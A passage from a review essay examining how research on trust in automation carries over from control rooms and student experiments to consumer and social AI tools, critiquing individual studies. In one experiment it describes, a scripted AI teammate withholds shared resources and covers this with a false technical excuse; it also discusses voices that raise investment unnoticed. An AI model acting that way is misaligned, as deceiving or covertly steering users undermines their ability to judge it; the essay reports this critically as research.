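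The assistant also differed between the two settings, although Selva has said that the team wanted to try exactly the same tool in both. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assistant's speech recognition became much worse in HERA, probably because of echoes. Crew members also needed to talk to it while their hands were busy with equipment. The team eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that campaign.

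The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series Staying Alive* (2024) used a comparison condition closer to what a crew far from Earth would have. Crew members on that analog mission performed a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre on a ten-minute communication delay, or with both the chatbot and the centre. This design can show whether the chatbot benefits a crew that can also wait for human help.

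Selva noticed that a couple of airline pilots in the HERA crews were more reluctant than others to use the assistant. At least one of them was also the mission commander. Selva thinks they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. With so few people, nobody can tell whether the reluctance came from being a pilot, being in command, or personality. Still, it suggests that "experience" is too broad a trait for the transfer formula, because an engineer and a pilot with 15 years each in their jobs may treat the same advice quite differently.

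### Signallers on an ordinary afternoon

Researchers can also deal with the gap between experiments and work by watching people do their jobs. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 railway signallers in four British control centres. All the signallers had used the same automation, Automated Route Setting, for at least five years.

The system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can switch it off but rarely do. More often, they block it from one section of track or set a route before the system does. The system does not show which route it will choose next, so signallers have to predict when it is about to do something they don't want.

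The researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only watching the screens, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. They spent the rest on planning, calls and, at one centre, level-crossing cameras. Across signallers, time spent watching ranged from 16% to 73%, and time spent intervening from 1% to 19%, although traffic at a given workstation was nearly the same each day.

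No signaller left his workstation for as long as three minutes. They often sat back and watched in a relaxed way, then sat up when they expected to have to act. Balfe and colleagues suggest that experienced people use these two kinds of watching to save effort. Measuring only how long they looked at the screens would miss this skill.

Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the automation. Their overall trust in it was about neutral. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. This looks like what Lee and See call specificity, where trust depends on the situation. It also means the automation was least useful when the signallers had the most to do.

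#### Understanding or reliability?

Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened less trusted the system more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought the system was. The researchers therefore propose that understanding matters more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work, and that trust in such work may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory.

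The second half of that conclusion goes too far. In a laboratory experiment, people use aids that are right 60% or 90% of the time, so reliability can explain why their trust differs. The signallers all used the same system and largely agreed about what it did well and badly, so its reliability can't explain why some trusted it more than others, however much reliability matters. If an update made the system choose the wrong route twice as often, the signallers would probably trust it less, just as students would.

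The finding about understanding is also tentative. It rests on a comparison of eight people who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. The comparison covered 19 statements and three kinds of activity, so two or three differences would probably look significant by chance. The researchers found nine, all in the expected direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the individual results. Behaviour was not very stable either. One signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

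Observation also cannot show whether signallers who understand the system see less need to step in, or whether those who leave it alone learn more about how it behaves. The study did not assess whether the interventions were right, so a signaller who often stepped in may have distrusted good automation or may have prevented delays that a less attentive colleague allowed. In an experiment, researchers could teach half the signallers how the system makes decisions and then count necessary and unnecessary interventions in both groups.

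### Fighter pilots and one bad drone

Experienced people might also be better at distrusting only the machines that are unreliable. In earlier laboratory studies, one unreliable machine lowered people's trust in the reliable machines beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for this effect among 13 current and retired US fighter pilots.

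The pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a target on the ground. One drone was unreliable in four missions, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two. The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it did raise their workload, presumably because they had to watch it.

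In some missions the researchers gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately. It made no clear difference, perhaps because the pilots were already doing so.

Lyons concludes that researchers should test theories in realistic settings and, where possible, on people other than students. That is good advice, but the experiment doesn't show that expertise protected the pilots, because no students flew the same missions. The realistic cockpit, the clearer signs of which drone had failed, and the need to pick a single drone could each have encouraged people to judge the machines one by one. The study of 17 Army aviators described earlier also had no novices for comparison. With 13 people, Lyons's experiment could have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons stresses the small sample and the need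 for replication.

### When students are good enough

Professional operators are scarce and expensive to test, so researchers can't replace every student with one. In *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, Lau and Boring (2022) argue that whether students are acceptable depends on the decision the results will inform and on what happens if that decision is wrong, so no general rule can settle it. They call this perspective consequential validity.

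Lau and Boring's main example is a way of designing control-room displays to help operators deal with events nobody anticipated. Much of the early evidence came from college students using a small simulation of two water reservoirs. Lau and Boring think this evidence supports using such displays in a new nuclear plant much more strongly than installing them in an existing one. A new plant has a long period of testing before it opens, and can hire and train its staff around the displays. Operators at an existing plant have habits from the old displays, which might make them perform worse with the new ones for a long time. Students have no such habits, so testing more students would not reveal the problem. A later study found that the displays did help licensed operators in a full simulator of their own plant.

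Licensed operators in a full simulator are the most realistic choice for estimating how often operators make rare errors, but it is impractical to test enough of them to observe errors that happen once in thousands of attempts. Researchers can test enough students in a simplified simulator. Lau and Boring therefore support using students, alongside research that compares the two groups and identifies which scenarios suit the simpler equipment.

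They also describe surgical trainees whose eye movements got worse after some practice, even as they worked faster, before both reached their best. This complicates the transfer formula, which treats people as either beginners or experts. If half-trained operators resemble neither group, averaging the two won't give a sound estimate for them. The most dangerous users of an assistant may be those who have begun to hurry but don't yet know its faults, though none of these studies tested that.

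Lau and Boring offer a way of thinking rather than a procedure, and they say that a full framework would be premature. Their approach still gives fairly clear answers for Daphne-AT. The student experiment was enough to justify developing the assistant further, because a wrong decision would waste only some research money. It would be a poor basis for taking away a crew's emergency chart. Before doing that, NASA would need a test with trained crews, the real chart and some wrong diagnoses from the assistant.

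### Scripted errors and language models

The assistants in most of these experiments also fail differently from current AI tools, because researchers write the errors in advance. They decide that the aid will diagnose, say, 80% of faults correctly, choose which diagnoses will be wrong, and know which readings would expose each error. This lets them calculate overreliance precisely.

A language model that answers whatever an operator types has no such fixed rate, because its accuracy depends on what people ask. Its overall accuracy is a weighted average, like the transfer formula. Suppose an assistant is right about 98% of documented faults and 60% of undocumented ones. If 95% of the faults in an ordinary year are documented, it will be right about 96% of the time. If a fire damages several systems at once and half of the resulting faults are undocumented, it will be right 79% of the time.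 An operator whose trust matched the assistant's accuracy in an ordinary year would trust it too much during the fire. An experiment that held accuracy constant at 96% could not reproduce this mistake.

The errors also take different forms. AFIRA named one cause, which was either right or wrong. A written answer may name the right cause and give the right procedure but send the operator to the wrong valve. If an answer makes four independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81%. The operator can also accept part of an answer and reject the rest, so counting each answer as accepted or rejected no longer describes what the operator did. Manzey and colleagues listed in advance the checks needed for nine faults, but researchers can't do this for every possible written answer.

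Operators may also get weaker feedback. AFIRA's users learned of a wrong diagnosis within about a minute, because the alarm stayed red. A wrong explanation of why a pump is noisy might never have a visible consequence, so an operator could have months of apparently good experience with an assistant that had been wrong many times.

Which faults the aid gets wrong also matters. In the first Berlin experiment, AFIRA misdiagnosed a fault that nearly everyone could diagnose without it, so its users could probably have caught the error by looking closely. If a language model fails mainly on unusual faults that its documents don't cover, operators may have little experience of them either. An experiment that places errors on easy faults would then overestimate how many of the model's mistakes people can catch.

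Daphne-AT lies between a scripted aid and an open chatbot. In the TWiT interview, Selva explained that it originally recognised only questions the team had programmed, which made it accurate but narrow. A language model now handles the conversation, while most of the answers still come from a database of equipment, normal readings, known faults and procedures. Selva says using the database helps to control hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. The assistant is therefore safest on faults that engineers have already described, but for those a crew may need only the emergency chart. Selva expects assistants to be most useful with unknown faults, but there Daphne-AT would have to reason beyond its database, and the crew would have less to check its answers against.

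To make scripted errors more realistic, researchers could collect a language model's answers to operators' questions, have specialists mark the mistakes, and replay both correct and incorrect answers to trained operators in a simulator. The researchers would still know which answers were wrong, and the errors would occur on the kinds of question the model actually gets wrong. Operators could not ask follow-up questions about a replayed answer, so a second group would need to use the live model, with specialists judging its answers afterwards.

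## From safety-critical work to everyday tools

Students, analog crews and signallers differ in many ways, but the studies had nearly all of them oversee equipment that could hurt someone if it failed. Most people instead encounter automation in a spelling checker, a banking app or a list of recommended films. Pak, Rovira and colleagues, in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (2017), note that such products rarely need constant monitoring and rarely cause anyone to lose a job or get hurt. They cite Hoff and Bashir's review of 127 studies of trust in automation, in which the most common subject, with 31 studies, was a combat target identification aid.

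When errors have milder consequences, researchers should interpret a lack of checking differently. Suppose three in ten recommended films are duds, and a viewer gives up on a dud after 20 minutes. Starting a film without checking wastes six minutes on average, so reading reviews for ten minutes isn't worthwhile, and a viewer who skips them is not complacent. This reasoning doesn't extend to every consumer product, because some errors, such as those of an insulin pump, can kill.

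Being busy should also affect people differently when they use everyday tools. In the flight simulation, people with other tasks missed faults because catching them required looking back at the gauges repeatedly. Someone using a spelling checker sees each suggestion while writing, without having to look elsewhere. Automatic bill payment differs from both because few people watch it even when they have nothing else to do.

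Voluntary use affects how trust recovers. After AFIRA's early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, and the students had to stay for all of them. Someone who deletes a navigation app after one bad route doesn't see the later good routes that might have restored their trust. Surveys of current users can therefore overstate trust among everyone who tried an app. If 40 of 100 people quit with an average trust of 3 out of 7, and the other 60 stay with an average of 5, a survey of current users would give an average of 5, although the average for all 100 is 4.2.

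Consumers also get little training. The AFIRA students spent hours learning which readings would confirm a diagnosis, but few drivers know how to test a blind-spot alert. Checks by untrained users should therefore catch fewer errors than the laboratory results suggest. Most users will also have had no practice with failures, so they will meet their first one in real use.

Finally, many everyday tools give advice that has no clear right answer. This makes overreliance and underreliance hard to calculate at all.

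### Sixteen short stories about products

Pak's team tested whether trust depends on the kind of product. They surveyed 53 cadets at the US Military Academy, 59 university students and 36 adults with an average age of about 70. These groups total 148 people, but the analysis covers 146. Everyone read 16 short stories about people using consumer electronics, banking services, transport technology or health devices. The product worked in half of the stories and failed in the rest. Half of the products gave information, like a blood glucose meter, and half acted by themselves, like an insulin pump. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

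Trust averaged 5.1 for products that worked and 4.3 for those that failed (ηp² = 0.30, a large effect). Nearly all of this difference, which resembles the usual laboratory result, came from the students. The table shows the gaps in average trust for each group, and its last row combines the four kinds of product into pairs.

| Gap in average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
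| Worked minus failed | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gave information minus acted by itself | −0.1 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Electronics and transport minus banking and health | 1.0 | 0.2 | About 2 |

Both the kind of product (ηp² = 0.36) and whether it gave information or acted (0.42) had large effects overall. The effects of reliability (0.57), acting alone (0.74) and the kind of product (0.24) differed greatly between the groups.

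The interaction between domain and reliability matters most for transfer, because it concerns whether failures lower trust more for some kinds of product than for others. It was statistically significant (ηp² = 0.11), but Pak and colleagues followed up only effects above 0.14 and did not report how much reliability mattered in each domain. Each story also featured a different product. Comparing a working health device with a failing one meant comparing a pacemaker with an insulin pump, so some of the interaction may come from differences between the particular products.

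The researchers suggest that military culture teaches cadets to trust their equipment and that older adults value technology that keeps them independent, but they acknowledge that they measured neither. Oddly, each group in the table has one gap of about two points, but in a different row. The groups may really differ this much, but the same pattern would appear if the data files listed the stories in a different order for each group. The article does contain at least one labelling error, since its list of products gives the weather radio as reliable and the pacemaker as unreliable, while the sample stories have them the other way round. Someone should recheck the raw data before relying on the differences between groups.

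The study included no industrial task, so it can't show that results from process control fail for consumer products, but it gives a reason not to assume that reliability affects trust equally everywhere. Pak's team go too far in concluding that the cadets and older adults were unable to calibrate their trust. Each story described only one product's success or failure, and a weather radio that gives one useless warning may still be right 99% of the time. The students, whose ratings fell by two points, may have overreacted.

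### Making agents worse on purpose

In the University of Illinois dissertation *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) tested the idea that an automated agent with flaws might encourage people to use their own judgment and so calibrate their trust better. In four experiments, each with a different task, people used agents, some of which were deliberately imperfect.

In one experiment, 526 people used a recommender to choose films to watch. Rodriguez made some versions less reliable by adding errors of up to two stars to the ratings they predicted. Some versions also explained their recommendations or gave users more control over them. Participants answered eight questions about films before and after using the recommender, such as which genre had the highest average rating. In another experiment, 529 people played a game in which they split restaurant bills with two simulated diners. An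 agent advised participants whether to order a hotdog or a lobster, and participants took a similar test about the game.

In both experiments, test scores held up best with a reliable agent that offered no explanations or extra control. Making that agent less reliable lowered scores. In the film experiment, errors reduced the loss of knowledge when the agent had either explanations or extra control, but not when it had both. In the restaurant game, errors made the loss worse when the agent gave explanations. These effects were small, about half a question on the test, and no error-prone agent led to scores as high as the plain, reliable one did. Rodriguez attributes the losses to excessive trust, but these two experiments measured knowledge rather than trust.

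A third experiment seems to support the idea more strongly, but it doesn't show that people benefit from a teammate that performs worse. In it, 104 people worked with two automated hunters to catch a fleeing target on a screen. Teams made 3.87 captures per round when the hunters often swerved at random, compared with 3.50 when they rarely did, and trust did not clearly change. The swerving seems to have improved the performance of one hunter, which had simply been following the target. Swerving led it to cover more of the screen and intercept the target more often, and its own captures rose from 0.85 to about 1.25 per round.

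The warehouse experiment came closest to the control-room studies. In it, 119 people decided whether packages contained the right item, with help from four robots in turn. The robots were right about 24, 22, 18 or 12 of 24 packages, and people could also look at a blurry scan. They trusted the more reliable robots more, as Li's participants had trusted the reliable Bucky more, even though only game points and a small bonus were at stake. But when they later ranked the robots, they put the perfect one almost level with the one that had made two mistakes, and did not clearly separate the one that was right 18 times from the one that was right 12 times.

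Half of the participants did the warehouse task in virtual reality, and Rodriguez concludes that this improved their calibration. The measure behind this conclusion is doubtful because it treats trust as perfectly calibrated when people leave decisions to the robot as often as the robot is right. A robot that is right half the time about a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. People should never leave the decision to it, but by this measure they should do so 50% of the time.

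The four experiments can't isolate the effect of the task, because Rodriguez changed the definition of reliability along with the task, from errors in predicted ratings to swerving to the share of correct answers. Still, the warehouse results suggest that trust can follow reliability in a low-stakes game when each answer is clearly right or wrong.

### Correcting faces and choosing words

People may judge a system differently when they correct its mistakes than when they adjust it to suit their own opinions. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, compared these situations in three experiments. The system was right 80% of the time throughout and never learned from feedback, although the researchers told many participants that it did.

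In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which the system had marked human faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected it by deleting or drawing boxes. This task is objective because a face is either there or not. In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed extracts that the system had labelled as history or computer science. Some also edited the list of five words that had contributed most to each label. Editing the list is more subjective, since two sensible people could choose different words.

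In the new analysis by Honeycutt's team, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in any of the three experiments. This does not support the claim in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in the objective task. In the face task, people who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but this effect was small (generalised η² = 0.037). The drop in trust comes from the team's 2020 study, and two of the four groups in the new face experiment reuse data from that study.

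A clearer difference appeared over time. People's estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first and last rounds of the face task but rose in both text experiments, although the accuracy never changed. The researchers suggest that people remembered the obvious mistakes in the face task, while in the text tasks they may have come to accept the system's reasoning as they thought about which words mattered. The researchers describe the changes as growing distrust and mistrust, but a rise or fall makes calibration worse only if it moves the estimate away from the true 80%.

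It is also unclear whether subjectivity caused the difference, because Honeycutt and colleagues never varied it directly, as they acknowledge. The text system showed which words it had used, and this explained its answers better than a box around a face did. Asking whether an extract came from a history book was also as objective as asking whether an image contained a face. In a better test, all participants would see the same extracts and word lists. The researchers would tell half of them that experts had agreed on the five correct words, and ask the others to choose the words they personally found most relevant.

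### When the right answer is a matter of taste

To measure calibration, researchers need to know which recommendations were right. AFIRA's alarm showed this, but film recommendations have no equivalent signal. Researchers could instead use whether viewers enjoyed a film, but viewers only know this for films they have watched.

Suppose a service recommends 100 films, and a subscriber watches 60 of them and enjoys 45. The subscriber might have enjoyed all of the other 40 or none of them.

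| Measure | If they would have enjoyed none of the other 40 | If they would have enjoyed all of the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 45% | 85% |
| Overreliance | 15 of 55 (27%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Underreliance | 0 of 45 (0%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |

The viewing history can't show whether the subscriber relies on the service too much or too little. An experimenter could pay people to watch all 100 films, but their enjoyment might still depend on their mood at the time. The recommendations might also change people's taste, and so change the standard by which they judge later ones. A service may also have its own reasons for promoting a film, so what people believe about its intentions is a separate question.

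Calibration still has some meaning here. Researchers could ask subscribers how many of the next ten recommended films they expect to enjoy, have them watch all ten, and compare each prediction with the number enjoyed. Each result would describe one person's expectations of one service, so researchers couldn't use it as a general accuracy figure for the service.

### A concept made for operators

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that missing data is only part of the difficulty. Researchers developed the idea of calibrated trust to help operators of automated systems at work decide when to rely on their tools. They have since applied it to medicine, law enforcement, investment and advice from language models, according to Benk and Sokol without examining whether its assumptions still hold. It assumes that someone can judge whether the advice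 is correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the person's goals and options are already settled.

Their example is a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. An experiment that scored the tool on distance would count this as appropriate reliance, since the hiker accepted correct advice. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

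Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where people know or could list the possible situations and outcomes, and large-world problems, where they don't know all of these and may have no way to find out. They think calibration is useful for small-world problems. For large-world problems, they want AI tools that also help people work out their goals, find options and choose a way of deciding, which might not involve following the AI. They offer this as a rough framework and have not tested it in an experiment. They admit that judging the process instead of the outcome is hard to accept, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

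The best reply they discuss is that calibration needs a more precise definition. They cite a 2024 framework by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, which uses statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with the best possible use of the information. The comparison requires knowing how much each outcome matters to the person. Suppose the left path takes 60 minutes with a 5% chance of injury, and the right path takes 80 minutes with a 1% chance. If the hiker considers an injury as bad as 1,000 extra minutes of walking, the left path is equivalent to an average of 110 minutes and the right path to 90. The tool's recommendation is wrong for this hiker, even though it is right about the distance, and researchers could count following it as overreliance.

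Benk and Sokol respond that this works only once someone has settled the options, probabilities and values. A hiker in fog, for example, may not know any of the probabilities or have thought of waiting.

Lee and See's definition of trust addresses another part of the objection, because it concerns whether an agent will help people achieve their goals, which is broader than whether its output is correct. By that definition, a hiker who trusted a distance calculator to keep them safe misplaced their trust. Their idea of specificity also allows for the hiker to trust the tool about distance but not about shelter. However, neither idea helps a person who hasn't yet worked out what they want.

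Benk and Sokol's criticism therefore applies to certain decisions, in control rooms as well as at home. Researchers can measure calibration for a spelling checker or a banking app much as they do for AFIRA, because they can check whether the tool caught a misspelled word or paid a bill on time. But a plant manager may face a large-world problem when a fire damages several systems and the manager has to choose between shutting down, evacuating and continuing to fight the fire. Knowing that the assistant correctly diagnoses 79% of faults would help the manager decide whether to believe its diagnosis of a pump, but not how much risk to accept to save the plant.

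## From performing a task to social interaction

Performance-based trust rests on how well an agent does its task, while purpose-based trust rests on what people think the agent intends or was built by its makers to do. A film service, for example, may promote a film because it earns the company more money, so subscribers have reason to ask what the service is for as well as how often its suggestions are good. So do users of a companion app or an AI tutor.

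Purpose rarely came up in the control-room experiments, because the aids were designed to serve their users' own goal of preventing accidents. Li argues that researchers can no longer assume this shared goal. Software that coordinates self-driving cars, for example, might delay one passenger to keep traffic moving for everyone else.

Two agents with the same error rate can call for different kinds of caution. Suppose two shopping assistants each give bad advice 10% of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second makes them only on the 20% of questions where its maker could profit from bad advice, and it gives bad advice on half of those. Someone who knows only the error rate would trust both assistants equally, but someone who also knows that the second one serves its maker's profit could accept most of its advice and check only the answers where the maker stands to gain.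 Judging purpose can therefore improve calibration, but people may also mistake a friendly manner for good intentions.

### A teammate that fails and a teammate that withholds

Li compared the two kinds of trust in an online game. Each of the 180 participants explored Mars with an AI teammate. Both players had their own rover, and they shared a team rover.

In each round, the participant starts with ten units of power and gives some to the AI, say five. The AI tries to double the gift, and the participant sees whether it worked. If it did, the AI has 20 units and the participant has five. The participant divides those five between their own rover and the team rover, and guesses how the AI will divide its 20. The game then shows the results, and the AI speaks a short message. The team rover returns twice as much as the individual ones, but only if the players have put 200 units into it by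 the end. Otherwise they lose what they put in.

Everyone played 15 rounds. In the first five and the last five, the AI doubled every gift and put all its power into the team rover. In the middle five, it twice failed to double the gift for half of the participants, which is a failure of performance. For the other half, it twice put only 60% of its power into the team rover and kept the rest, which Li treats as a violation of purpose.

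Participants rated the AI after every five rounds on four words about performance, such as "reliable", and four about purpose, such as "kind". Average trust in the middle rounds was 5.78 out of 7 when the AI had failed to double and 5.41 when it had withheld power. The table shows Li's model estimates of how trust and behaviour changed from the first five rounds to the middle five for people who heard no apology.

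| Change from the first five rounds | AI failed to double | AI withheld power |
|---|---|---|
| Rated trust, out of 7 | −0.02 | −0.6 |
| Units given to the AI, out of 10 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Share the participant expected the AI to give the team, out of 10 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Share the participant gave the team, out of 10 | −1.4 | +0.4 |

Two failures to double had almost no effect on trust, perhaps because they looked like bad luck. Two rounds of withholding clearly lowered trust, and after five more rounds of full cooperation it was still about 0.2 points below its starting level.

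Li concludes that purpose outweighs performance, but the two violations did not cause equal losses. In the round described above, a failure to double leaves the AI with 15 units for the team rover instead of 20, a loss of five. Withholding 40% of 20 units causes a loss of eight. Withholding removes more from the team rover however much the participant gives, so part of the extra drop in trust may reflect the larger loss. Li acknowledges that the study did not specify how large a loss each violation caused.

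Withholding also lowered ratings on the performance words, which Li takes as a sign that people's doubts about the AI's intentions spread to its ability. But those four words were "consistent", "dependable", "predictable" and "reliable". An AI that contributes everything in some rounds and 60% in others is less consistent, so these ratings may have been accurate.

People's behaviour followed their trust loosely, as in the control-room experiments. Neither violation clearly changed how much they gave the AI. Those who saw it withhold power kept contributing to the team, and Li suggests that they distrusted the AI and took charge, making up its shortfall to secure the larger reward. This makes sense when the team rover earns double, but Li thinks people might stop cooperating if it earned only slightly more than their own rovers.

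However, the evidence that withholding made people more generous is weak. The significant result (p = 0.049) is the difference between the two groups, and most of that difference comes from the people who contributed less after a failure to double.

### Apologies, promises and a change of voice

Trust repair means trying to restore trust after an agent has let someone down. After each violation in the rover game, a third of participants heard the AI apologise and explain, a third heard it apologise and promise that it wouldn't happen again, and the rest heard only "Let's continue the task." The table shows how far average trust fell.

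| Message | After failures to double | After withholding |
|---|---|---|
| No apology | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Apology and explanation | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Apology and promise | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Li recommends an apology with an explanation after a purpose violation, since trust fell only half as far with one (0.30 rather than 0.60). The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Li's significant result depends partly on the odd finding that an explanation went with a larger fall in trust when the AI had failed to double. Among people who saw the AI withhold power, the difference is right on the edge of statistical significance.

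The content of the explanation may matter most. After withholding power, the AI told people, "My sensors need some power for calibration this round." This presented a selfish act as a technical need, which gave people less reason to think badly of the AI's intentions. Such an explanation improves trust calibration if it is true, but if it is false, it hides the conflict of interest that the user most needs to know about.

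The AI made its promise after the first violation, broke it three rounds later, and then made it again. Among people who saw the AI withhold power, those who heard the promise also later contributed less to the team. Li compares this to research on people, which found that deception makes later promises less effective. The result is a good reason not to let an agent promise what its software can't guarantee, but it doesn't show how people respond to a promise the agent keeps.

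Li's second study, with 120 people, used the apology and explanation throughout and varied the AI's voice during the middle five rounds. Li adjusted the resonances and pitch of a synthetic male voice to match how people in the habitat experiment had sounded when their trust was high or low. The voice had no overall effect on rated trust, though men rated the low-trusting version as kinder. Later in the game, people who had heard the high-trusting version gave the AI more. The two groups differed by about 1.8 units in how much their gifts changed between the first and last five rounds (p = 0.017).

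By those last rounds, everyone was hearing the same neutral voice again, so the effect, if it is real, persisted after the voices stopped differing. Li tested the voice's effect on several outcomes and in combination with several other factors, which makes a chance result more likely. In a small pilot, six of eight listeners had preferred the low-trusting voice.

If a voice can raise investment without raising rated trust, designers could use it to influence people who don't notice. The voice would raise investment just as much in an agent that deserved none, so it can't improve calibration by itself. Li calls for caution on these grounds.

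The rover game is still a game, with a shared task and a score. Participants could see exactly how much the AI had kept, had known it for half an hour at most, and had no personal attachment to it. People who confide in a companion app rarely get such clear evidence of the app's purpose.

### Does a warm manner hide mistakes?

In the University of Glasgow thesis *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) varied both an AI's manner and its reliability. In the first experiment, 44 participants had 90 seconds to identify each of 30 places from street photographs. They received suggestions, usually different ones, from an AI and a supposedly human teammate whose answers Bailey had scripted. The AI was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest, while the teammate was right 30% of the time. For half of each group, the AI called itself Pixie and wrote warmly, and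 for the other half it gave plain technical answers.

After each place, participants rated who had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Bailey used this as an indirect measure of trust.

| Average influence of the AI | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 76.8 | 61.5 | 15.3 |
| Warm style | 68.8 | 65.2 | 3.6 |

Reliability made a clear difference when the AI was plain but little when it was warm. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.042) and suggests that warmth made people less sensitive to mistakes. Bailey goes further and concludes that people trusted the poor AI more when it was warm, but the difference between 65.2 and 61.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73).

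Answers to a direct question about trust at the end support that conclusion somewhat better. The warm version of the poor AI scored one point higher than the plain version, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). People also found the warm version clearly more likeable and more intelligent, though the two were equally accurate. With only 11 people in each group, these results are a better reason to run a larger experiment than to adopt a design rule.

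Bailey warns of overtrust, but this task can't show that any occurred. Even the poor AI was right twice as often as the human teammate. Participants who worked with it identified about half of the places correctly, and they would have identified more by copying it every time. A participant persuaded by a warm manner to follow it more often would therefore probably have done better. Overtrust would be dangerous in a task where people have a better alternative to the AI, such as a reading that settles the question.

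Bailey's second experiment, which analysed data from 40 people, added emojis to the AI's answers. Face emojis made the poor AI more likeable than it was without emojis, but emojis had no clear effect on trust. People can apparently like an agent more without trusting it more. However, reliability had no clear effect on the trust ratings after each place either, so the experiment may not have been well suited to detecting changes in trust.

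In a third experiment, 31 people worked with an AI whose style matched their preferences, opposed them or was assigned at random. Bailey reports that a matching style can help trust and that a mismatch does more harm. However, everyone in the matched group preferred a friendly style, so the effect of matching is hard to separate from the effect of friendliness, or of being someone who likes it.

A talking robot produced a larger effect. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve puzzles with one of two versions of the same robot. One version offered encouragement and help when someone seemed stuck, while the other mostly answered direct questions. In the 24 sessions where the robot understood enough speech to hold a conversation, average trust was 67 out of 100 for the encouraging version and 39 for the other. Puzzle accuracy was similar,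 at 66% and 60%.

Warmth may not fully explain why trust rose without better results. The encouraging robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of its exchanges, compared with 68% for the other robot, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. When Heron and Lau included the five failed conversations, the estimated effect roughly halved and was no longer clearly different from zero. A kind manner seems to do little for trust unless the robot is also minimally competent.

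### Trusting agents and trusting people

If people trusted artificial agents just as they trust each other, designers could borrow from decades of research on human relationships. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines 146 studies to test whether they do. In each study, participants dealt one to one with an artificial agent or a person, and the two performed equally well. The effect sizes below are differences measured in standard deviations, and a negative number means a lower result for agents.

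| Response | Studies | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust, such as taking a risk on the partner | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Rated trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

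The evidence favours no average difference by about 13 to 1 for behavioural trust but by less than 3 to 1 for rated trust, so people may rate agents slightly lower. The results for rated trust also varied greatly between studies, and sampling error explains only about a quarter of that variation. The average could therefore be near zero because people trust agents more in some settings and less in others.

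People were much less generous towards agents and thought them less competent, even though the agents did equally well. So someone may rely on an agent's advice as much as a friend's but feel little obligation to treat the agent fairly, which could matter in any task that depends on reciprocity.

Zhou and colleagues can't show whether people forgive errors in agents as readily as in people, because the partners always performed equally well. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) did vary performance. Participants solved 36 arithmetic problems, or identified emotions in 36 photographs of faces, after seeing an answer from an AI, a robot or a person. The partner's first 12 answers were right, the next 12 were wrong, and the last 12 were right.

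Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the person, but before the emotion-judging task they did not. They seem to have expected software to be good at arithmetic. When the errors began, trust in the AI and in the person fell by different amounts. So even when people trust an AI and a person equally for performing equally well, they may react differently when each makes mistakes.

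The meta-analysis has other gaps that matter for social use. Most of its studies covered a single meeting in a laboratory or online, and all participants were adults, mostly from Western countries. It excluded group interaction, and none of the studies of generative AI that the researchers found met their criteria. When people only imagined the encounter, they rated agents well below humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs, but this difference disappeared in live encounters. Reactions to written stories, like those Pak's team collected about consumer products, may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat an agent they talk to.

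### What carries over to tutors, companions and groups

Few experiments have yet varied how often a language model is wrong during social use, so predictions about such use mostly have to come from experiments on tasks. Some transfer better than others.

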